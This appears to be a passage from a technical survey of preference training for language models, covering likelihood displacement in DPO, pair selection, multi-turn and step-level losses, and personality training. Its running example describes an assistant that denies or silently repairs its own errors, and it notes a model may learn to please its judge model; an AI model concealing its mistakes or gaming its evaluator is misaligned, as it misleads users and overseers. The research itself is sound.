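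A response may appear in several pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified case that an update makes a response more likely if the response wins more often in the data than the model's current probabilities imply. At the start, the implied win rate is one half for every response. If the pairs are A over B, A over C and B over C, A wins both its comparisons and becomes more likely, while C loses both and becomes less likely. B wins one and loses one, so at first the two effects on its probability cancel.

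### How the chosen response can become less likely

Now suppose that the data contain only the pair A over C. The table compares the loss for four distributions:

| Distribution | A (admits) | B (fixes silently) | C (denies) | Loss on A over C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.693 | 5.4 |
| Admissions rise | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.567 | 7.3 |
| Silent repairs take over | 0.10 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.474 | 6.3 |
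| Ideal optimum | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.403 | 8.7 |

When silent repairs (B) take over, the loss is lower than when admissions (A) rise to 0.50, even though A, the best reply, is half as likely as before training. The loss depends only on how A's probability has changed relative to C's, and C's has fallen to a three-hundredth of its old value while A's has only halved. B doesn't appear in the loss, so its probability can rise by whatever A and C lose.

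The loss permits this outcome but doesn't by itself produce it. If each reply had its own adjustable parameter, every update on this pair would make A more likely. But in a neural network, all replies depend on the same parameters, so an update aimed at one reply also changes the probabilities of others. Kim and colleagues tested this and found that after one update on a single pair, the chosen response and another similar in meaning both became more likely, while the rejected one became less likely. After one update on a whole set of pairs, many chosen responses had become less likely.

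Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement and showed that it can shift probability to an answer that means the opposite of the preferred one. They used DPO to train small models on a single prompt with one-token answers. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, but the tokens that gained probability were harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was one of the tokens that gained the most.

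Their theory explains how training can make an opposite answer more likely. A model's output layer has a vector for every token. When each response is a single token, training subtracts the rejected token's vector from the chosen token's. Each token's log-probability then changes in proportion to the inner product of its own vector with that difference, plus an amount that is the same for all tokens. Suppose the vectors have two numbers, one for how affirmative a token is and one for how emphatic. Let "Yes" be (1, 0), the chosen token "No" be (−1, 0) and the rejected token "Never" be (−2, 1). Then "No" minus "Never" is (1, −1), and the inner products are 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −3 for "Never". "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both, because the subtraction has cancelled most of the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share.

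For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the two responses. Training on highly similar pairs caused severe displacement, while training on the least similar pairs made the chosen responses more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict displacement, so two responses can be worded differently and still be similar enough in the model's representations to cause it.

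They then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model generated two responses to each request, and a judge model marked refusals as better than non-refusals. Because the models already refused most of the time, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the requests, and a reward model chose the better one. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the drop.

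A developer who wants to make a fairly candid model more candid could have the same problem. Most sampled pairs will contain two candid replies that differ mainly in wording, so they will lack a value gap, which is a clear difference in the value that the two responses express. Training on these pairs could reduce candour, and the training loss would not show the decline.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test data as well as on the training examples. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of it to outlier tokens within a response, whose probability drops sharply. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) give a more general explanation, proving that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective that penalises change only on the responses in the dataset. If some response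 outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as any in it, any optimum of that objective gives every response in the dataset at most 37% (1/e) of its reference probability.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that a model can rank more and more pairs correctly without producing better replies. Developers should therefore track the log-probability of the chosen responses during training, as well as the loss and ranking accuracy.

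The usual remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen response, scaled by a coefficient $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)]$$

With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the loss in the example is 0.636 when admissions rise to 0.50 and 0.704 when silent repairs take over, so the better model now has the lower loss. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used a coefficient of 0.1 and a KL penalty on each token to train personalities into three open models.

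In the refusal experiment, the added term also stopped the fall in refusals, but filtering out similar pairs raised the refusal rate further. This makes sense because the term protects the chosen response but doesn't make an uninformative pair more informative. Pipano and colleagues instead changed the loss itself, dividing beta by the ratio of a response's current probability to its reference probability, so that the constraint on a response strengthens as it becomes less likely. In tests on summarising Reddit posts, their method reduced displacement and performed competitively with DPO.

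### The models that minimise each loss

SFT and DPO allow different outcomes even with perfect training. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) prove that as the SFT loss approaches zero, the probability of the chosen response approaches 1 and that of the rejected response approaches 0. As the DPO loss approaches zero, the probability of the rejected response also approaches 0, but that of the chosen response can settle at any value above 0. Any model that brings the SFT loss to zero therefore also brings the DPO loss to zero, but the reverse is not always true.

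Their counter-example has three responses with reference probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and a single pair that marks the 0.3 response as better than the 0.2 response. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero, although the chosen response has become less likely and most of the probability is on a response that nobody judged. SFT would give the chosen response a probability of 1. (The SFT half of the theorem assumes one chosen response per prompt. With several, the SFT loss can't reach zero, and the best the model can do is reproduce their proportions.)

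Kim and colleagues describe the full set of DPO's minimisers. Given any minimiser, scaling the probabilities of all the responses in the dataset by a common factor and distributing the remaining probability over other responses in any way produces another minimiser. In the expenses example, if the labels for A and C follow the Bradley–Terry proportions, the loss fixes the ratio of A to C at 731 to 1. The ideal optimum has this ratio, but so does a model that repairs the error silently 90% of the time, admits it 10% of the time and almost never denies it. Adding pairs that contain B removes the freedom to shift probability to B in this way. A dataset for candour should therefore include evasions and silent repairs as well as denials, because training can otherwise move the model towards responses that the pairs leave out.

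Yin and colleagues also observed the difference in practice, in small coding models trained on 2,500 examples per task. SFT steadily raised the log-probability of the preferred programs. DPO lowered the log-probability of every kind of program they tracked, including the preferred ones and some that were even more efficient, and shifted probability to whatever output was already most likely. They conclude that SFT is enough when the best answer is known and checkable, and that DPO can help after SFT when a better answer than the chosen one may exist. They call this exploration, but DPO draws no new samples during training, so whether the model improves depends on whether its most likely output is already good. When the training target is a trait such as admitting errors, the chosen example is seldom the best possible, so DPO could lead to better responses but could also move the model away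 from the trait.

### Turning scores into pairs

When each prompt has several scored responses, the simplest rule is to pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of this rule in which a judge model does the scoring. It keeps a helpfulness pair only if the best response scores more than 6 and beats the worst by at least 2 points. It also excludes pairs in which one response is more than one and a half times as long as the other, which limits one accidental difference in style that a model could learn from the pairs.

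This rule would turn the three expense replies into the single pair A over C, leaving B unconstrained. Taking more than one response from each end keeps somewhat more of the ranking. In *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains research agents, the two best runs on each task each form a pair with each of the two worst, which produced about 21,000 pairs. (Training on whole runs brings further problems with losses over many turns.)

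A pair of responses with a large score gap adds little to training if the model already orders the pair correctly, because the pair's weight in the gradient is then small. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore selects the pair with the largest product of score gap and estimated gradient weight. This favours pairs that differ clearly in score and that the model still orders incorrectly.

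### The quality of the chosen response

Some earlier studies favoured a large gap and others a moderate one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the gap from that of the chosen response's quality. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt into tiers from best to worst. They then trained the same eight-billion-parameter SFT model on different pairings. The scores below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model to test general chat quality, and are corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers.

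| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.7% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Varying the rejected response changed the result by at most 2.9 points, while varying the chosen one changed it by 10.7. In a further test, improving the chosen responses while keeping a similar gap between chosen and rejected responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points, but widening the gap with identical chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4. Large gaps may seem helpful largely because the chosen responses in those pairs tend to be better.

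Kim and colleagues improved the chosen responses in stages. They sampled new responses from the model, kept the one a reward model scored highest, and retrained. The retrained model beat ordinary DPO in only 52.7% of comparisons after the first stage, but in 58.6% after the second.

Lambert describes a rival view, the delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues, which holds that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, applied it by pairing responses from a 32-billion-parameter model with responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. The results of Pan and colleagues are compatible with this view, because even training on pairs of low over worst doubled the untrained model's win rate. A model can evidently still learn from a mediocre response if it is paired with a clearly worse one. Once the gap is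 clear, though, improving the chosen response seems to help more than finding a worse rejected one. The evidence for both views comes mainly from tests of general ability, and the findings may not hold when training a trait. For candour, the rejected response may need to be a particular kind of evasion, whatever its overall quality.

Pan and colleagues prove that DPO nearly reduces to SFT when the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones are sampled from the model as it trains. When beta is small, the weight on each pair in the gradient stays near one half. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ over a model's own samples is zero because probabilities sum to 1, so the push against the rejected responses averages to roughly zero. This leaves the SFT gradient on the chosen responses plus a KL penalty. In their experiment, this form of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared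 with 35.8% for plain SFT on the same chosen responses.

When a teacher writes every chosen response and the untrained model writes every rejected one, the first update in ordinary DPO is, on average, an SFT step on the teacher's text. The comparison with rejected responses begins to matter only as the model moves away from its old replies. A preference optimisation method therefore doesn't necessarily teach much by contrasting better and worse responses.

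### Teacher-written and on-policy responses

Maiya and colleagues paired responses from a large teacher model and the student to the same prompts. The teacher received a written description of the personality and answered in character, while the student answered without the description. This guarantees that the two responses differ clearly in the trait, even if the student never shows it unprompted, but they also differ in everything else that distinguishes the teacher from the student.

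Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, compared two sources of chosen responses while training a model of 1.9 billion parameters to refuse unsafe requests. The refusals were written either by people or by the model itself, after a system prompt instructed it to refuse. The human refusals had high perplexity, meaning that the model assigned their wording a low probability. Training on them made the model refuse too much and forget other abilities, whereas training on its own refusals had neither effect. They give no refusal rates for this comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

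Their sample pair, two refusals to explain how to create a computer virus, suggests a further reason for the difference. The human-written refusal apologises and invites another question, which would fit almost any request. The model's own refusal explains what harm a virus does and suggests ways to protect a computer. A refusal that depends on the request is less likely to teach the model to refuse everything.

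The same technique should work for candour. A developer can instruct the model to admit its mistakes, sample replies, then remove the instruction and use those replies as the chosen responses to the original prompt, so that the admissions are in the model's own words. The technique fails only if the model can't produce a good admission even when told to.

Including some of the model's own responses in the training pairs may work better than using none or only those. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model itself, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. Replacing 20% did no better. When the chosen responses were poor, the same change added only about two points. Lambert likewise reports that some on-policy data helps, because the comparison then includes text that the model would produce.

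### Beta and the learning rate

Pan and colleagues give 0.03 to 0.1 as the usual range for beta. At these values, training updates shrink only after the model has shifted considerably. The weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.1 once the ratio of chosen to rejected probability has grown by a factor of $9^{1/\beta}$, which is 81 for a beta of 0.5 and about 3.5 billion for a beta of 0.1. For two replies of 200 tokens each, the larger factor amounts to a relative change of about 12% per token.

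The learning rate and the number of passes through the data therefore also limit how far the model moves. For the Index model, Li and colleagues used a beta of 0.1, a single pass through more than 100,000 pairs, and a learning rate of one millionth, a tenth of the rate they had used for SFT. On a three-point scale, DPO raised the model's writing score from 2.47 to 2.59, while its factual knowledge score fell from 2.22 to 2.12.

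## Comparing whole trajectories

The DPO loss compares two replies to the same prompt, but two conversations or agent runs share only their opening. After that, both the model's turns and the responses from a user, a program or another model can differ. A judge's verdict on a whole trajectory therefore covers many decisions, including some the model didn't make.

Suppose an assistant gets an expense total wrong in two conversations. In the first, it admits the error but later invents a company rule to justify another wrong figure. In the second, it silently fixes the total and makes no further mistakes. A judge model scores the second conversation higher for candour because the first contains an invented rule. DPO on this pair then pushes down the probability of every assistant turn in the first conversation, including the admission.

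Working out which turns earned a score is called credit assignment. *RTPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for agents, points out that runs starting from the same request can reach substantially different situations by the same turn. When that happens, a difference in their final scores is a poor guide to which action at that turn was better. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) adds that routine turns make training updates noisier without providing any signal on average.

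The partner's behaviour also varies. Suppose that admitting an error scores 8 with a patient user and 4 with an irritable one, while a silent repair scores 7 and 3. Admission is better with either user. But if each conversation is assigned a patient or an irritable user at random, the silent repair wins a quarter of the comparisons, because it was paired with the patient user and the admission with the irritable one.

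### Turns, steps, segments and sessions

Most preference losses for trajectories are versions of one formula, which differ in the turns they include and the weight they give each turn. Write $h_t$ for the history before turn $t$, $y_t$ for the model's output at that turn, $S^+$ and $S^-$ for the included turns of the chosen and rejected trajectories, and $w_t$ for the weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{t \in S^+} w_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^+ \mid h_t^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^+ \mid h_t^+)} - \beta \sum_{t \in S^-} w_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^- \mid h_t^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^- \mid h_t^-)}\right)\right]$$

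As in SFT, a mask leaves out everything the model didn't write.

| Level | What the loss compares | What the developer must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | Two replies to the same history | Which reply is better | Leaves later turns untrained |
| Step | Two actions by an agent in the same situation | Which action is better | Actions are hard to judge singly |
| Segment | A few consecutive turns from the point where the trajectories part | Where the mistake is | Somebody has to find the mistake |
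| Session | All the model's turns | Which trajectory is better | Pushes down sound turns in the loser |

### Learning from failed runs

In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) introduced exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), a session-level method that became a model for learning from failed trajectories. They first trained an agent by SFT on expert runs. The agent then attempted each training task once, and the researchers paired its attempt with the expert's run whenever the two earned different rewards. DPO on these pairs produced a new agent, which could attempt the tasks again.

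They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat in a simulated online shop, a science laboratory and a household. The table gives average rewards out of 100. "New" tasks are variations that didn't occur in training, such as boiling lead when the training task was to boil water.

| Training | Shop | Laboratory | Laboratory, new | Household | Household, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert runs | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
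| SFT on expert runs and the agent's own successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

The second row shows a form of filtered SFT, which helped somewhat on familiar tasks but hardly at all on new ones. ETO scored 12 points higher than SFT on the new laboratory tasks. The failures evidently contained information that additional successes did not.

ETO depends on a competent starting model, however. When Song and colleagues skipped the initial SFT and let the untrained model generate all the runs, ETO lowered the model's reward in the shop from 17.9 to 12.5, while filtered SFT raised it to 48.4. Repeating ETO also stopped helping after two rounds, or after one in the household. Every round used the same tasks and expert runs, and the researchers think the agent overfitted to them.

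They also tried a step-level version, in which the agent followed the expert's run up to some point and then chose one action itself. With the same settings as ETO, the reward in the shop fell to 8.3. Gentler settings raised it to 62.8, about the level of SFT. The researchers suspect that final rewards were too inaccurate a measure of single actions. But they also acknowledge a flaw in their session-level loss, which treats a failed run as wrong from the first action.

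### When the normalising term cancels

In DPO's derivation, the normalising term $Z(x)$ cancels because both replies have the same prompt. Song and colleagues kept this derivation and treated a whole trajectory as one long reply. $Z$ is then a sum over all possible trajectories from the prompt, so it still depends only on the prompt and cancels even if the two trajectories differ in length. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) uses the same form, although it calls the resulting supervision coarse.

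This shortcut has a different flaw. It treats the environment's responses as if the model could choose them. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, repeated the derivation with a separate KL penalty at each turn. Write $V(h_t)$ for the best result the model can expect from history $h_t$ onwards, after subtracting the penalty. For a trajectory $\tau$ in which the model has $H$ turns, the reward is

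$$r(\tau) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)} + V(h_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{H-1} \Big[V(h_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\, V(h_{t+1})\Big]$$

The session-level loss uses the first sum. $V(h_1)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between two trajectories with the same prompt. The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse the environment's responses were than expected. When the command fully determines a program's output, this sum is zero and the loss is exact. Xiong and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, which meets this condition. Over several rounds, their method raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on the MATH benchmark from 46.1% to 51.2%.

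When the partner is a person or another language model, luck doesn't cancel out, so the loss is biased. In the expenses example, training would reward the assistant for the user's patience. Xiong and colleagues suggest training a second network to estimate $V$ and using it to correct each comparison for luck, though they note that this removes much of the difference between direct preference training and ordinary reinforcement learning.

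The best-known objection to session-level losses concerns length instead, and it comes from another formulation. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, introduced a method called DMPO. It penalises changes in the occupancy measure $d(h, y)$, which describes how often a model ends up in each combination of history and output. The aim is to steer an agent back towards familiar situations after a mistake. Each turn now has its own reward:

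$$r(h_t, y_t) = \beta \log \frac{d^*(h_t, y_t)}{d_{\text{ref}}(h_t, y_t)} + \beta \log Z$$

Here $Z$ is a constant, but it occurs once per turn. Subtracting the total for a rejected trajectory of $T^-$ turns from the total for a chosen one of $T^+$ turns therefore leaves $(T^+ - T^-)\,\beta \log Z$, which is zero only if the lengths are equal. Shi and colleagues removed this term by normalising each total for length. Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) object in *SDPO* that the theory does not justify this normalisation and that DMPO also applies its discount factor twice. Their segment-level direct preference optimisation (SDPO) compares segments of equal length so that the terms cancel.

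The objection about length therefore holds when each turn has its own reward based on the occupancy measure, but not when the whole trajectory has one reward, because $Z$ then appears only once on each side. A judge that gives a conversation a single score for candour better fits the whole-trajectory version, where the partner's randomness causes the error.

SDPO's derivation also seems to have a gap. The occupancy measure at any turn is a product that includes the probabilities of all the model's earlier turns. Summing it over a segment with three model turns should therefore give those turns weights of 3, 2 and 1, but the published SDPO loss weights them equally. Equal weights follow from the whole-trajectory formulation, where length was never a problem. The support for using segments of equal length is therefore mainly experimental.

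DMPO gives earlier turns more weight. With four turns and a discount factor of 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.71, 0.45 and 0.21. This could suit an agent whose first steps determine the rest, but it would give little weight to an admission in the last message. In a test with noisy rejected runs, many of which contained repeated actions or meaningless words, DMPO beat the plain session-level loss in eight of ten comparisons, by at most 2.5 points out of 100. Its advantage was clearer when the rejected runs were long. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) has since used DMPO for agents that work in a command-line terminal. Shi and colleagues call DMPO a good approximation, because no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in every changing environment.

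### SDPO on social conversations

Ma and colleagues compared these losses on SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two characters with private goals negotiate, cooperate or compete. It has 90 scenarios with five pairs of characters each. GPT-4o rated how far the tested character achieved its goal, from 0 to 10, and the effect on the characters' relationship, from −5 to 5.

The starting point was Llama-3.1-8B, cloned from conversations by GPT-4-turbo in the separate SOTOPIA-π scenarios. The cloned model then held new conversations with itself and with GPT-4o, and those with a goal score below 7 became candidates for the rejected side. The researchers turned them into pairs in three steps:

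1. GPT-4o picked out a turn that mattered for the goal and that the model could have handled better.
2. The model continued the conversation from just before that turn five times. The best continuation became the chosen session if it scored higher than the original.
3. GPT-4o selected the part of the chosen session that explained the improvement, and the researchers took a segment of the same length from the rejected session.

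This produced 1,019 pairs, and 89% of the selected segments were three turns long. Three of the researchers checked 40 pairs by hand. On average, they considered GPT-4o's choice of turn correct in 27 cases, debatable in 11 and wrong in 2.

The table shows the results, averaged over three partners: the model itself, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The last column is the mean of the goal and relationship scores.

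| Training | Goal | Relationship | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before cloning | 7.38 | 2.19 | 4.78 |
| Cloning | 7.51 | 2.81 | 5.16 |
| Cloning, then SFT on the chosen sessions | 7.53 | 2.82 | 5.17 |
| Cloning, then DPO on one turn | 7.69 | 2.98 | 5.34 |
| Cloning, then DMPO | 7.90 | 2.96 | 5.43 |
| Cloning, then ETO | 7.90 | 2.99 | 5.45 |
| Cloning, then SDPO | 8.07 | 3.19 | 5.63 |

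Further SFT on the winners added almost nothing, while SDPO gained 0.47 starting from the same model and using the same winning sessions. On the benchmark's hard scenarios, cloning and further SFT both averaged 3.86, against 4.44 for SDPO. The winners were the model's own samples, so most of their text was already likely and imitating it changed the model little. SDPO also learned from the contrast with the losing segments. Part of the difference may, however, come from SFT imitating whole sessions while SDPO trained only on the decisive part. An SFT run on the winning segments alone would have distinguished between these explanations.

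Ma and colleagues tracked the gap in probability between chosen and rejected segments. Single-turn DPO widened the gap at the first turn but barely changed it at later turns, whereas SDPO widened it across the whole segment. A developer who trains a model only on the turn in which it makes an admission therefore has little reason to expect it to stay candid in the next few replies.

Longer segments weren't always better. When the model talked to itself, its goal score was 7.95 with one-turn segments, 8.40 with three turns, 8.34 with five, and 8.56 when GPT-4o chose the length for each pair. Including everything after the mistake on both sides, which meant using the session-level loss on SDPO's own pairs, gave 8.19. That was no better than ETO on fresh conversations (8.29), so most of SDPO's advantage over ETO seems to come from cutting the segments rather than from resampling at the mistake.

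Segments of unequal length did worse, which Ma and colleagues take as support for their theory. Training collapsed when the rejected segment had three turns and the chosen one had one, and again with five and three, but not with the lengths reversed. A simpler explanation may be that when the rejected segment is longer, a model can reduce the loss by making its usual text less likely in general, which eventually stops it from writing normally.

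Using a stronger teacher did not help either. Chosen sessions generated by GPT-4-turbo scored higher than the model's own, but training on them gave a self-chat goal score of 8.11, compared with 8.42 from training on sessions the model generated with itself as partner. This agrees with the single-turn evidence in favour of on-policy data.

These results have several limits. GPT-4o was the judge, one of the partners, and the model that located mistakes and selected segments, so the model trained with SDPO may have learned to produce what GPT-4o rates highly. This possibility is worth taking seriously because people's ratings rose much less than GPT-4's in the SOTOPIA-π study, and no people rated the conversations here. Each score comes from a single test run, so the difference between ETO and DMPO is meaningless. ETO and DMPO also trained on different pairs from SDPO, with chosen sessions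 sampled from the beginning.

All the preference methods made the model talk more. Ma and colleagues argue that good social strategies need more words. When they ended SDPO's conversations early to even out the amount of text, it still did better than the other multi-turn methods. SDPO also came first in an experiment with Mistral, another small model.

Later work on SOTOPIA has moved towards scoring single utterances and using reinforcement learning. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) criticises SDPO for ignoring the effects of individual utterances, and reports a goal score of 7.17 on the hard scenarios when using rewards for each utterance. *SAVOIR* (2026) divides credit among utterances using Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

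### A gain at 32 billion parameters but not at 8 billion

In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) applied session-level DPO to agents that answer financial questions with data tools. Each question came with 30 candidate tools, many of them deliberately similar. The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B by SFT on runs from leading models. Each model then attempted a separate set of questions. When the reference run ranked above the model's attempt on the evaluation rubric, the two became a preference pair.

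SFT taught both models to choose tools. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures agreement with the reference run's choice of tools (F1), the 8B model rose from 0.22 to 0.58 and the 32B model from 0.33 to 0.60. The effect of DPO after that depended on the model:

| Measure | 8B, SFT | 8B, SFT then DPO | 32B, SFT | 32B, SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tools (F1) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
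| Runs without a final answer | 10.2% | 16.3% | 43.9% | 5.8% |
| Quality of the final answer (1 to 5) | 2.52 | 2.35 | 1.93 | 2.71 |

Cao and colleagues attribute the gain at 32B to the rejected runs, which were the SFT model's own failures. In a common failure, the model stopped before giving an answer. DPO trained the model directly against stopping early, whereas SFT had shown it only finished runs. At 8B, DPO increased the average number of tool calls from 5.8 to 7.0. The smaller model chose its tools less accurately, so many of the extra calls returned irrelevant data, and the model often filled its context window before it could answer.

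A rough calculation supports the first part of this explanation. Runs without an answer score 1 on the rubric. Without those runs, the 8B model averages about 2.7 after SFT and 2.6 after DPO, and the 32B model averages about 2.7 and 2.8. Finished answers were therefore about equally good in all four cases. DPO mainly changed how often the agent finished, which accounts for around four-fifths of the 32B model's gain in answer quality.

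This also weakens the conclusion that DPO needs a large model. The 32B model left 32.1% of its runs unfinished before any training, and SFT raised that share. This gave DPO a frequent and obvious fault to correct, whereas the 8B model left far fewer runs unfinished after SFT. With only two models, the effect of size can't be separated from that of the kind of failure each one happened to have. Cao and colleagues also used the same rubric to select the preference pairs and score the test. They checked the rubric's judge carefully against people and a second judge, but on other models' runs.

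A model's own failures provide a specific signal for training a trait. If an assistant usually admits errors but drops the subject without correcting them, pairs built from its own conversations will target that habit. Pairs whose rejected conversations come from elsewhere may target a fault the assistant doesn't have.

### Comparing single actions at the same state

Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, returned to step-level comparison but did not estimate an action's quality from the final reward, which was the part that had failed in ETO. Before each action in an expert's run, the model in training proposes four actions of its own. The program discards any that are invalid or equivalent to the expert's, and the most probable of the rest becomes the rejected action. The expert's action is the chosen one. Both actions follow the same history, and the method doesn't need to execute the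 rejected one, so a partner's luck can't affect the comparison.

Agents can express one action in several formats, and Chen and Yuille worried that DPO would learn the format along with the decision. They therefore rewrote both actions in a pair in varying ways, for example by renaming tools, while keeping the decision the same. They also kept an SFT term in the loss. The table gives percentages of correct or successful results for Qwen3.5-9B on a test of tool use, a simulated shop's customer service and a test of web navigation, averaged over three training runs:

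| Training | Tool use | Customer service | Web navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.5 | 21.7 | 45.6 |
| SFT with rewritten formats | 92.2 | 23.8 | 52.4 |
| ETO | 92.5 | 20.9 | 56.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.6 | 40.0 | – |
| Agentic-DPO | 94.1 | 41.4 | 64.4 |

On tool use, most of the improvement over SFT came from rewriting the formats. In customer service, where an agent deals with a user over many turns, rewriting added only about two points, while the full method added nearly 20. The full method matched reinforcement learning there, and its training steps took 1.6 times as long as SFT's, compared with 13.6 times for reinforcement learning. ETO's result varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points.

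The method has two drawbacks for training a trait. Like cloning, it doesn't cover situations that arise only from the model's own mistakes. It also treats every action that differs from the expert's as worse. A program can check whether two tool calls are equivalent, but two honest admissions may have few words in common, so a developer would need a judge to confirm that the rejected reply is less candid.

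### How close the first step is to SFT

Chen and Yuille also prove exactly how DPO's first update relates to SFT when the rejected responses come from the untrained model. The proof concerns logits, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities. Let $q$ be the expert's distribution over actions in some situation, and suppose that the rejected action is a random sample from the reference model. With the initial weight of one half, each pair raises the logit of the chosen action by an amount proportional to $\beta/2$ and lowers that of the rejected action by the same amount. Averaged over all pairs, the gradients are

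$$\nabla_z \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{\beta}{2}\,(\pi_{\text{ref}} - q), \qquad \nabla_z \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \pi_{\text{ref}} - q$$

Suppose the expert always admits the error in the expenses example, where admission (A), silent repair (B) and denial (C) start with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. An SFT step changes the three logits in the proportions +0.8, −0.5 and −0.3. A DPO step with a beta of 0.1 changes them in the same proportions, but by one-twentieth as much. SFT already lowers the logit of each alternative in proportion to its probability.

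Deliberately choosing the rejected reply changes the direction of the step. If the rejected reply is always the most likely mistake, B, the proportions become +1, −1 and 0. The step now acts only against silent repairs and leaves denials to later steps. Chen and Yuille prove that this step still moves the model towards the expert, but no longer in the same direction as SFT.

Agentic-DPO relies heavily on imitation. It uses a beta of 0.008 and gives the SFT term a coefficient of 0.5, so by the formula for random rejected actions, the SFT term is at least 125 times as strong as the preference term at the start. Without any initial SFT, the 2B model's accuracy on tool use was 0.0%, because it never learned the required format. Without the SFT term in the later loss, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 72.5%, below the 83.4% for SFT with rewritten formats. The ablations don't include a model that continued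 with the SFT term alone for the same extra rounds, so additional imitation may account for some of the method's gain.

The proof suggests that the choice of rejected responses matters more than the choice of loss. If the rejected responses are selected for a particular failure, rather than being typical outputs, DPO differs from SFT from the first step. This fits the SOTOPIA results. SDPO's rejected segments came from low-scoring conversations and began at a turn GPT-4o had identified as a mistake, so training against them moved the model in a direction that imitating the preferred segments could not.

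## Choosing a method for personality and manner

Personality is convenient for comparing SFT with DPO because psychologists have a standard way to describe it. In the Big Five model, they rate people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood), usually with a questionnaire. Researchers who trained language models on these traits with both methods reached different conclusions, partly because they tested the models in different ways.

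### One set of replies for both methods

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, built a dataset that suits both methods. They began with 846,304 Facebook posts and the Big Five scores of their authors. For each trait, they fine-tuned a small model to continue a post as an author from the top or bottom third would. The small models made poor conversation, so the researchers used them only to steer Llama-3-70B while it wrote replies in 10,000 everyday situations. At every step, a program combined the logits of the two models:

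$$z_{\text{combined}} = z_{\text{large}} + 0.5\, z_{\text{small}}$$

Tokens that suited the trait became more likely, while the large model kept the reply coherent. This method produced 100,000 single-turn dialogues, with a high and a low version for each trait. In one situation, a friend has just helped the speaker out of trouble. The highly agreeable reply thanks him warmly, and the disagreeable one accuses him of trying to win favour.

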